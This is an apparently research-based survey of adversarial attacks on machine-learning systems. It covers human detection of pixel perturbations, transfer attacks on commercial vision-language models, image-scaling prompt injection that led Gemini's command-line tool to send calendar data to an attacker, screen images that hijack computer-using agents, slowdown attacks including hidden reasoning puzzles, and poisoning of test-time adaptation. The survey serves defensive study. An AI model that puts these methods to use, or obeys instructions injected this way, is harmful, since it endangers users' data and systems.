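The experiment shows that a high LPIPS score does not prove that a change is visible. A low score on a plainly altered image would be a more worrying error for a claim of invisibility, but this attack did not try to produce one. An attacker who limits LPIPS instead of epsilon, however, is searching for changes that the measure underrates, so people still need to check the final images. Ghildyal and Liu checked their images by eye themselves, without a separate panel of viewers.

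### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

In the usual test, researchers show people a mixture of clean and perturbed images and ask which are perturbed. Papers often report only the hit rate, which is the share of perturbed images that people flag. The hit rate depends on how willing people are to say "perturbed" as well as on what they can see, so someone who flags every image gets a hit rate of 100%.

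The false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people flag by mistake, makes it possible to separate the two. Signal detection theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of oddness, which varies from image to image, and that the viewer flags an image when the impression passes a personal cutoff. Perturbed images look odder on average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

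d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people flag 42% of perturbed images and 42% of clean ones, d-prime is 0 and they can't distinguish the two. With 42% hits and 10% false alarms, it is about 1.1. A viewer who becomes more cautious has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but the same d-prime.

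### Two results at 8/255

Two recent studies found very different detection rates at 8/255, the most common epsilon. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people identified more than 80% of images perturbed at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested images from M-Attack-V2, an attack aimed at commercial AI models. People identified 27.4% of these images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

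Zhao and colleagues also report the false-alarm rate, which is how often viewers wrongly flagged clean images. It was 2% at 16/255, so d-prime is about 1.85, and 6.9% at 8/255, so d-prime is about 0.88. Both d-prime values are approximate because they come from averages over groups of viewers.

In the paper, 58% of the images at 16/255 passed the human check, largely because viewers were cautious about calling an image perturbed. Viewers with the same d-prime who set their cutoff halfway between the averages for clean and perturbed images would have caught about 82% of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones. At 8/255, viewers who set their cutoff the same way would have caught about 67%.

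Caution about flagging images could therefore explain much of the gap between the studies. Redgrave and Czajka plot their false-alarm rate but don't state it in the text. With 80% hits and 10% false alarms, d-prime would be 2.1, far above the result for M-Attack-V2. With the same hit rate and nearly 50% false alarms, it would be about the same as for M-Attack-V2.

The designs of the main detection and visibility tests differ in several other ways.

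| Study | People | What they saw | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | 42 | One image that they altered in steps, with the original available | 299 by 299 |
| Fezza and colleagues | 18 | Original and altered image side by side | 299 by 299 |
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 | Single images, with five versions of each photograph in the set | 224 by 224 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 groups, size not given | Single images, half of them perturbed | Not given |

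Redgrave and Czajka gave people more help. Before the test, each participant saw one clean image next to a version perturbed at 8/255 and another next to a version at 1/255. The 50 test images came from ten bird photographs, each shown clean and at four values of epsilon, so participants could compare versions of the same bird from memory. Four fifths of the images were perturbed, so anyone who sensed this had a reason to answer "perturbed" when unsure. In the M-Attack-V2 test, half the images were perturbed, and the paper mentions no practice examples. Neither paper mentions a limit on viewing time.

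The perturbations also differed. Redgrave and Czajka attacked bird classifiers directly, while M-Attack-V2 averages its calculations over many overlapping image crops. On average, M-Attack-V2 changes a pixel value by about three quarters of the maximum that an 8/255 bound allows. Bird photographs also often have plain sky or water in the background, where noise is easier to see.

A second test by Zhao and colleagues is good evidence that the type of attack affects how noticeable a perturbation is. Ten people each saw 40 images, all perturbed at 16/255, with ten from each of four attacks. The researchers told them that half were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 most altered. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor. SSA-CWA changed pixel values slightly more on average than AnyAttack, yet people picked its images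 much less often. Because everyone had to choose half the images, these percentages only compare the attacks with one another and are not detection rates.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same people both kinds of perturbation on the same photographs, with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. Until then, the low hit rate for M-Attack-V2 does not show that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible. People in that study still did better than chance, and Sen and colleagues found a threshold of about 4 steps on the panda, which also suggests that attentive viewers can see some perturbations of this size.

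In all four studies, researchers told people to look for changes. Someone scrolling past a picture would probably notice less, but none of these tests measured that. Human checking would be a poor safeguard where attacks are rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 images, 10 of them perturbed at 8/255. A reviewer who performed like the viewers in the M-Attack-V2 test would catch about three of the ten and wrongly flag about 690 clean images.

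An attacker who worries about visibility can often use a smaller epsilon. Redgrave and Czajka report that people almost always missed perturbations at 1/255. In the same paper, AutoAttack at that size cut an ordinary bird classifier's accuracy from 73.7% on clean images to 0.15%. Whether people can see a perturbation of 8/255 therefore makes little practical difference for an undefended model that the attacker knows completely. It matters more for attacks on robust models and attacks that have to transfer to an unfamiliar system, because these usually need larger changes.

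### Perturbations that sway people's choices

Detection tests measure whether people notice a change, but a perturbation can also influence how people see a picture, even if they would dismiss it as noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* by asking people about the content of images rather than about tampering.

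In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw an image, then a high-contrast pattern that cut short their processing of the image. They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were large, changing pixel values by up to 32 on a 255-step scale, and pushed neural networks towards the wrong label. For comparison, the team also added the same perturbations upside down, which kept their size but removed most of their effect on networks. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones.

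Changes that large might have hidden useful parts of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this possibility because people given unlimited viewing time still made slightly more errors with the working perturbations, 13.5% against 8.9%.

Three further experiments avoided the problem by using smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps, and giving people unlimited time. Each had between 389 and 396 participants, who saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph did not show a cat. One version carried a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other carried the mirror image of that perturbation. In another, the two versions pushed networks towards two different wrong labels, such as cat and truck. Since the photograph was the same, only the perturbations could produce a consistent preference.

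In all three experiments, people chose the image predicted by the networks' responses about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This bias appeared for every target label and grew with epsilon. The effect is small, since choosing the predicted image 55% of the time corresponds to a d-prime of less than 0.2. People also still saw the original object in the photograph, whereas a network may classify the same image as something else with high confidence.

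The control images make it unlikely that people were reacting to noise in general. The images that swayed people most also tended to have the most effect on a network the team had not used to create them. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are probably sensitive to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images. They also found that networks that rely more on shape match human choices better.

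## Imperceptible changes to images sent to commercial AI models

Epsilon describes the threat most accurately in digital attacks, such as those that use uploaded images, because a limit of 8/255 then applies directly to the file the service receives.

Many people now send pictures to vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which take images and text and answer in text. Their makers keep the parameters secret, so attackers usually develop altered images using public models and rely on the same images working against the commercial ones.

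### How a perturbation reaches a closed model

A vision-language model typically starts with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. Several good encoders are public, including versions of CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions.

The attacker picks a target picture, say of a child eating cake, and looks for a small change to some other photograph that makes its features resemble the target's. Write E for the encoder, t for the target picture and cos for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The problem is then:

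maximise cos(E(x + δ), E(t)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This calculation does not use the closed model, so the attack works only to the extent that the closed model responds to the same features as the public encoder.

The simple version transfers badly to commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined attacks that had failed on these models and found that their perturbations resembled evenly spread noise. The models ignored the noise or described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". The paper's own method, M-Attack, compares a different random crop of the altered picture with the target at each step. Because the perturbation has to resemble the target in many overlapping crops, it ends up containing recognisable pieces of the target, mostly near the centre. M-Attack also averages over several encoders, which favours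 features they share over features specific to one.

Matching whole pictures produced the closest match on the public encoders but succeeded least often on the commercial models. A better score on the public encoders, which stand in for the commercial models, may therefore mean only that the perturbation fits those encoders.

M-Attack-V2, which Zhao and colleagues first posted in February 2026, fixes a weakness in this search. In M-Attack, successive crops gave almost unrelated gradients even when they shared most of their pixels, because the encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches and a slight shift changes what falls into each patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at every step, which removes much of this noise. It also matches a few photographs similar to the target, which gives the search a steadier goal.

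### Success rates on commercial models

Li and colleagues tested 100 pairs of pictures with an epsilon of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. For each pair, the commercial model described the altered picture and the target, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.3 counted as successes. Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure and later revised their paper to cover newer models. A separate team (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated both attacks on 1,000 pairs in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* and required a score above 0.5 for success.

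| Test | Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4o | 95% | – |
| | GPT-4.5 | 95% | – |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | – |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 23% | 37% |
| | Gemini 3.1 | 28% | 44% |
| | Claude 4.7 | 53% | 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues, later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
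| | GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but on Anthropic's it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judging model changed between these tests, though that is unlikely to explain differences this large. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a different task, in which models judged whether an altered picture and caption matched. An older attack succeeded on 69% of pairs with two small GPT-4.1 models, but on 33% and 47% with two small GPT-5 models.

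The rates for the GPT-6 family are also noisy. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Luna 76% of the time in the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, but 58% of the time at 16/255 in their comparison of different epsilons. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna. Adding two more public models to the ensemble raised success on the original 100 pairs to between 73% and 83%, so the earlier rates are not an upper limit.

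Extra reasoning did little to prevent the attack. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning, gave the answer the attacker wanted 98% of the time. In some cases its output mentioned odd visual artefacts but still described the attacker's target.

Success depends heavily on epsilon. Zhao and colleagues report these rates for M-Attack-V2:

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
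|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

The headline rates come from the largest of these sizes. At that size, people told to look for tampering flagged 42% of the pictures. At 4/255, where the changes are harder to see, the attack usually fails on every model here except Grok 4.7.

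### How close the wrong answer is to the target

The similarity threshold for counting an attack as successful matters as much as epsilon. In the scoring guide that Wang and colleagues gave their judge, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means two descriptions share a general theme but are not very similar. By that standard, the 0.3 threshold in the other two studies would accept some loose matches. In the 1,000-pair test, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 68% at a threshold of 0.5, 22% at 0.8 and 6% at 0.9. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) reports a similar 4.7% at 0.9. Wang and colleagues' own attack was the strongest they tested, and its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 61% at 0.5 to 18% at 0.8.

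Zhao and colleagues also checked the answers for keywords that people had assigned to each target. GPT-6 Astra's answers contained at least half of the keywords for 50% of the pictures and all of them for 20%. So an attacker can often move a description towards a chosen subject, but has much less control over the details.

These results all concern individual components. A wrong description of an altered picture usually matters only when a program or a person other than the uploader relies on it. Eddoubi and colleagues give the example of an AI-generated picture that spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market. The commercial detector Sightengine rated it fake with 70% confidence. After the team added noise calculated on a public detector, Sightengine rated it real with 91% confidence.

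Attacks on medical images would be more serious. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of chest X-rays with GPT-4o and 83% with Claude 3.7. The targets were the same everyday photographs as before, so the models described an X-ray as an unrelated scene, which a doctor would notice at once. The test does not show that an attacker could replace one plausible diagnosis with another.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

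Some systems accept a model's answer only if its confidence score passes a threshold, and send the rest to a person. The threshold is an operating setting. An attacker who controls the score can change which cases a person reviews without changing the threshold or the answers.

In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues showed that image perturbations could lower a model's confidence in its correct answers and raise it in its wrong ones. They tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using white-box access and an epsilon of 8/255, and rejected any perturbation that changed even one character of the answer.

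The results give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than a coin toss. For every combination of model and question set, the median across seven ways of measuring confidence was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images and no higher than 0.09 under attack. The scores under attack still separated correct answers from wrong ones, but the wrong answers usually had the higher scores.

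The team then tested a gate set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 74% to 18%. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, the team found that the system did worse with the gate than it would have by accepting every answer. Reviewers would spend their time on cases the model had got right, and checking the answers alone would show no change.

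A real attacker would rarely know which answers are correct, so a second version of the attack lowered high scores and raised low ones. This brought the measure down to between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than chance, though the team could test it on only two of the seven kinds of score. A separately trained checking model resisted the attack until the attacker gained access to that model too. None of these tests involved a closed commercial model, where the attacker would have to achieve the same fine control through transfer.

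### What happens to the file before the model receives it

Services often resize or compress a picture before the model receives it. Compression discards fine detail, which can destroy a perturbation. Eddoubi and colleagues saved their adversarial pictures in a lossless format for this reason. M-Attack-V2 is sturdier, as Zhao and colleagues found when they processed the pictures before sending them to three older models:

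| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Purification adds noise to a picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. Heavy purification stops the attack but nearly redraws the picture, so it could also remove details the user cares about. JPEG compression does little to stop the attack, probably because a search over random crops already favours larger shapes that survive small changes.

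The original M-Attack images were 224 by 224 pixels, so the success rates may not apply to large photographs that a service has to shrink.

Shrinking an image can also make an attack possible. If software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel in every 16, an attacker can control the whole small picture by changing only those pixels and leaving the other 15 in every 16 unchanged. Other methods average neighbouring pixels but weight some more heavily, which allows a similar attack.

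*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when shrunk. The model reads the words correctly and treats them as a request, which is known as prompt injection. The method worked on several products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark.

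In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool, which then sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. This worked because the default configuration for the tool's connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, approved every action without asking the user.

An epsilon measured on the uploaded file is a poor measure of this kind of attack, because a few pixels may change a great deal and the harm comes from text that appears only in the smaller picture. The attacker needs to know how the service shrinks images, which Trail of Bits had to work out for each product using test patterns. The company recommends that services limit upload sizes instead of shrinking pictures, show users exactly what the model receives, and ask for confirmation before any sensitive action. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against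 Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, lists audio conversion among other processing steps that attackers could exploit.

### From a picture on the screen to an action

Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at its screen. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, studied agents for Windows that work in a repeating cycle:

screenshot → numbered boxes around buttons and text → resizing → vision-language model → line of code → action

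The computer runs whatever code the model writes, so if a picture on the screen makes the model write an attacker's code, the computer will run it without any further step.

The team altered a picture that covered about a seventh of the screen, as part of the desktop background or as an image in a social media post. They designed one set of pictures to make the agent run code that would overload the computer's memory, and another to make it open a pornographic website. A test counted as a success only if the model wrote the whole command, 33 or 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, exactly.

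A picture built for one user request and one screen worked every time in that situation, but never after the desktop icons or the surrounding posts changed. Pictures built for 12 requests and 12 screens together also worked on new requests and new screens. They succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose with normal randomness. When the agent reached the picture only after several steps of a longer task, the success rate on new screens fell to 67% for the memory attack and 42% for the website attack, even without randomness.

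These results depend on white-box access to the model, Meta's open Llama 3.2. The team built one picture that worked on three versions of the model but failed on a fourth, which had been left out of the search. Transfer is probably much harder for this attack than for M-Attack, because the model must produce an exact line of code rather than a roughly similar description. The picture also had to be in view, with no icons covering it, and in the social media tests it was always in the first post.

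Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. That would require many users to have agents running a model the attacker had prepared for. As one defence, the researchers suggest a separate check that compares the user's request with the proposed action and never receives the screenshot, so an altered image could not mislead it.

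### Monitoring and easier routes

A provider can monitor accounts for signs of an attack, such as hundreds of nearly identical images uploaded by someone learning from the model's answers. Transfer attacks largely avoid this detection because the attacker develops the image on their own computer and may need to upload it only once. If a victim's AI agent picks up the image, the attacker may not need an account with the provider. The success rates above come from researchers' own requests and don't measure how often a provider would notice an attack.

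A provider can also replace the model or change how it resizes pictures at any time, so an altered picture already posted online may stop working. An attacker who uploads files directly can try again with a new picture.

Attackers have simpler options for many purposes. Aichberger and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary pop-up windows and human-written instructions misled computer-using agents, including agents built on leading models. Neither method needs gradients, substitute models or a limit on pixel changes. However, a perturbed image has the advantage of containing no readable instructions that a text filter or a watchful user could catch.

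## Inputs that change a model's computing cost or its own parameters

An attack can make a model slower or more expensive to run while leaving every answer correct. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey these attacks and warn that a monitor that checks only the answers may miss them. A slowdown attack targets a step inside the system that takes longer for some inputs than for others, so it may need only one request of normal size, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with requests.

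### Sponge examples

In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. A language model handles text in tokens, so a sponge example can make it take more steps by splitting into more tokens or by leading to a longer output. Sponge examples can also increase energy use on some specialised chips, which save energy by skipping calculations that involve a zero. Many networks turn negative internal values into zeros, and a sponge example makes them produce fewer zeros, so the chip skips fewer calculations.

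Gu and colleagues report that sponge examples often increased the time and energy language models used by a factor of about 30, mostly by adding tokens. Shumailov's team also tested a commercial translation service without knowing its internals. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a single input raised the service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

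The evidence for images is much weaker. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that could not reproduce the original results and measured an energy increase of at most about 3% in image classifiers. Ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip zeros, so an input that produces fewer zeros adds little to their energy use. Epsilon is also of little use here, because one of the two original methods starts from random images and there is no original photograph to compare the result with (*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, 2024).

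The hardware route is more promising for an attacker when the target is a spiking neural network, a low-power model whose energy use depends on how often its units fire. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that flipped a limited number of sensor events, which raised internal operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left at least 98% of the answers unchanged.

### Networks that stop early when they are confident

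Some networks save computation on easy images. They have small classifiers, called exits, attached to intermediate layers, and they stop at the first exit whose confidence passes a threshold. A clear photograph of a dog may need only a few layers, while an unusual one goes through all of them.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, looked for small perturbations that would keep networks with early exits from stopping early. Ordinary PGD attacks failed and often made the networks stop even sooner, because the early exits became confident in a wrong answer. Their attack, DeepSloth, instead pushes every exit towards giving all classes the same score. With ten classes, each would score 10%, too low to pass any useful threshold.

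DeepSloth could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Efficacy, the score used to measure the attack's effect, is close to 1 if most images leave the network at its first exits and 0 if none leaves early. On CIFAR-10, DeepSloth lowered one network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and its accuracy from 89% to 13%, an accuracy drop that users would notice. A version designed to preserve the network's answers lowered efficacy to 0.02 while keeping accuracy at 81%.

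Early exits are especially useful when a small device runs the first layers and sends only uncertain images to a cloud server. Hong and colleagues estimated the delay for such a system, in which a trip to the cloud takes about 11 milliseconds:

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images sent to the cloud | 5% | 67% |
| Perturbed images sent to the cloud | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average delay, clean | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
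| Average delay, perturbed | about 11 ms | about 11 ms |

The delay grew about 22 times on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet, where the device already sent most images to the cloud. In both cases, the attack cancelled the savings from stopping early. It could not make the network do more computation than it would have done without exits.

These results are for an attacker who knows the network and can edit every image before the network receives it, for example through a compromised camera. Weaker attackers did less damage. A single perturbation reused on all images lowered the efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62, and perturbations built using a different network lowered it to 0.63.

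Adversarial training raised efficacy under attack only to about 0.33, and on clean images it reduced efficacy to 0.61 or less and accuracy to 72%.

### Detectors flooded with candidate boxes

An object detector proposes thousands of boxes that might contain an object, discards those with low confidence, and then removes duplicates. In this last step, called non-maximum suppression, the software keeps the most confident box, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The network does the same amount of work for every image of a given size, but removing duplicates takes longer when more boxes pass the confidence filter.

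Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, first tried Shumailov's approach on a detector, but it failed because most of the internal values were already non-zero. They then built a single perturbation that makes the detector report thousands of small false boxes in any frame of a driving video. The boxes hardly overlap, so the software cannot delete many at a time. Checking 80 boxes takes at most 3,160 comparisons, while checking 9,000 can take about 40 million.

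| L2 limit | Boxes to check | Time to remove duplicates | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| 30 | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| 70 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The time rose much less than the number of comparisons, probably because the hardware can do many comparisons at once. In a video test at the larger limit, the total time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, slowing the detector from about 40 frames a second to 16. If the change were spread evenly over a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, an L2 length of 30 would come to about 7/255 per value and a length of 70 to about 16/255. The version with a length of 30, which is closer to the usual epsilon, adds only about 11 milliseconds.

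The perturbation also had to match the detector. One built for YOLOv5, a widely used detector, did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Gu and colleagues describe a later evaluation, EVADE, which tested four attacks of this kind on 15 YOLO models. None of the attacks transferred between versions or model sizes. EVADE also concluded that when a graphics processor removed the duplicate boxes, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to use up a time allowance of 100 to 500 milliseconds. That conclusion came from timing artificial sets of boxes, not from running every attack on every device.

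Some newer detectors do not need to remove duplicate detections, but their output can still overload the software that tracks objects from frame to frame. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called TrackFlood that does this. At a perturbation size of 8/255, applying the same perturbation to every frame made the system take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with a common tracker, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. In a stress test at 32/255, the system took up to 13.5 times as long and every frame was late.

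### Puzzles hidden in what a reasoning model reads

Many language models now write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Its length depends on the input, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2+3. *Chatter Attack* (2026) states that the original sponge method, which increases internal activity, does not apply directly to such models, but an attacker can make the reasoning longer instead.

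Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, placed unrelated puzzles in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a question. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question as usual. The most effective puzzles had many small steps that the model could check. A puzzle's difficulty for people was a poor predictor of how many reasoning tokens the model used. Across three models, a simple sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923.

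No epsilon applies to added text. In the main tests, the attack usually added about 330 tokens to the input, and the team checked whether the answer was still correct and made no mention of the puzzle. A revised version of the paper from 2026 also covers three coding agents, which read the puzzle in a file of instructions:

| System | Task | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
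| OpenAI o1 | FreshQA (factual questions) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| OpenAI o1 | SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| Codex | Programming | 186 | 795 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Code | Programming | 225 | 622 | 2.8 times |
| OpenCode | Programming | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 times |

The 46-fold increase added only about 10% more extra tokens than the 13-fold one. The ratio is larger because o1 normally needs so little reasoning for those questions. The coding agents are real products, which the team ran with their standard set-up, and all the programs the agents wrote still passed their tests.

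Newer models have not become more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. Some of that rise may come from newer models reasoning longer in general.

The team also altered images by adding irrelevant details such as labels or a different art style. These changes increased the amount of reasoning by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 across three models, but they were easy for people to see.

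In other attacks, the user directly sends a prompt that makes the model do more computation. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports an average of 18,759 tokens per answer, almost seven times as many as for ordinary test questions. When Kumar and colleagues tried the method on o1 for comparison, it increased reasoning by only 12%, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

When a model controls a machine, a delay can matter more than the computing bill. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) tested attacks that place text in a vision-language model's field of view. In one example, the model took 47.7 seconds to choose an action for a vehicle with the attack text in view, compared with 8.2 seconds with random text.

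### What limits on computation cost

The obvious defence is to limit how much computation one input can cause. An early-exit network already has such a limit, because it can do no more than run all its layers. A designer who allows time for all the layers on every image will not miss deadlines because of DeepSloth, but must provide capacity that is normally idle.

To prevent long delays, a detector has to limit the number of boxes before it checks them for duplicates, which is the slow step. Gu and colleagues explain that YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000 boxes to this check and YOLOv8 up to 8,000. When the check ran on an ordinary processor, attacks could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's lower limit kept its delay under 500 milliseconds. Limiting the final number of detections doesn't shorten the check, because the software has already compared the boxes, but it does reduce the load on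 the tracker. EVADE lowered this final limit from 300 to 10, which left only 6 to 8 boxes under attack. It also reduced the count on clean images from 6 to 5, so the system lost some detections even without an attack.

Shapira and colleagues doubt that limits on processing time are suitable for a car. If the software stops whenever a frame takes too long, the attacker still deprives the car of that frame's detections.

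*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) lists token budgets and adaptive stopping among the existing ways to limit reasoning. A fixed budget is hard to set. A limit of 10,000 tokens would roughly halve the average token use of a ReasoningBomb prompt, but it would not stop o1 from using 7,150 tokens on a hidden puzzle. It would also interrupt legitimate work, since problems from a 2024 mathematics competition took 11,926 tokens on average in ReasoningBomb's tests. Kumar and colleagues point out that users who reach a limit may pay for an incomplete or empty answer. They suggest basing the budget on the user's question alone, because the attacker cannot edit it, but they did not test this.

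Filtering the text first also has drawbacks. Three security filters failed to flag the puzzles. When a second model removed irrelevant text, puzzles woven into the document's subject no longer caused extra reasoning, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. Paraphrasing the text cut reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, with accuracy of 40% to 50%. These accuracy figures are rough, because the undefended model scored 100% under attack, which was higher than its score without an attack.

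### How one image can change another image's result

A slowdown usually ends with the request, but some inputs have lasting effects. Hidden text, for example, has changed the stored settings of AI assistants. An image can change the model itself if the service uses test-time adaptation, which means it keeps updating the model using incoming data.

One common method uses batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that keeps internal values in a steady range. For each internal feature, the network takes the value z, subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

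normalised value = (z − μ) / σ

Normally, μ and σ come from the training data and stay fixed. Fog or camera noise can shift the values of all the images, so the stored μ and σ no longer match them. An adapting model recalculates μ and σ from the current batch.

Test-time adaptation can greatly improve accuracy. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar damage. The model misclassified 43.8% of the images without adaptation and an average of 18.3% across seven adaptation methods.

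The drawback is that the result for each image now depends on the others in its batch. Suppose a batch has four images and the model answers "dog" when the normalised value of one feature is above zero. The third image belongs to an ordinary user and the fourth to an attacker, who changes only their own image:

| | Feature values | Mean | Standard deviation | User's normalised value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
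| Before | 2, 4, **6**, 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 | Dog |
| After | 2, 4, **6**, 16 | 7 | 5.39 | −0.19 | Not dog |

The user's image is the same in both rows. A real attacker cannot set an internal value directly, but a network normalises many features in many layers, and the attacker can search for an image that shifts them together.

Recalculated statistics apply to only one batch. Some methods also update the model's parameters after each batch, and those changes carry over to later users. TENT, for example, updates parameters to make the model's predictions more confident.

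It is unclear whether any commercial product adapts to its users' inputs in this way. The attack studies used standard test sets, not live services.

### How serious the risk is

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model give a chosen wrong label to one unmodified image in a batch of 200 (*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*). The table shows how often they succeeded when the model adapted only its batch statistics. ImageNet-C is a version of ImageNet with corrupted images.

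| Attacker's images in the batch | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 40 | 93% | – |

The attacker could use any valid images, with no limit (epsilon) on how much they were changed. With a limit of 8/255, the attack needed 32 images to succeed almost every time on ImageNet-C. The attacker also knew the model's current parameters and could see everyone else's images in the batch. Few outsiders could get that access.

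Su and colleagues objected that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. In their tests, the attacker knew only the original model and could not see other users' images. A modified version of Wu's attack raised the average error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 18.3% to only 20.1%. Their own strongest attack raised it to 36.3%, still below the 43.8% error rate of the model that did not adapt.

Results varied widely around the average. That attack raised TENT's error rate from 19.7% to 73.9%, far above the rate without adaptation. The error rate for CoTTA, which averages its parameters over time, rose only from 16.5% to 17.5%.

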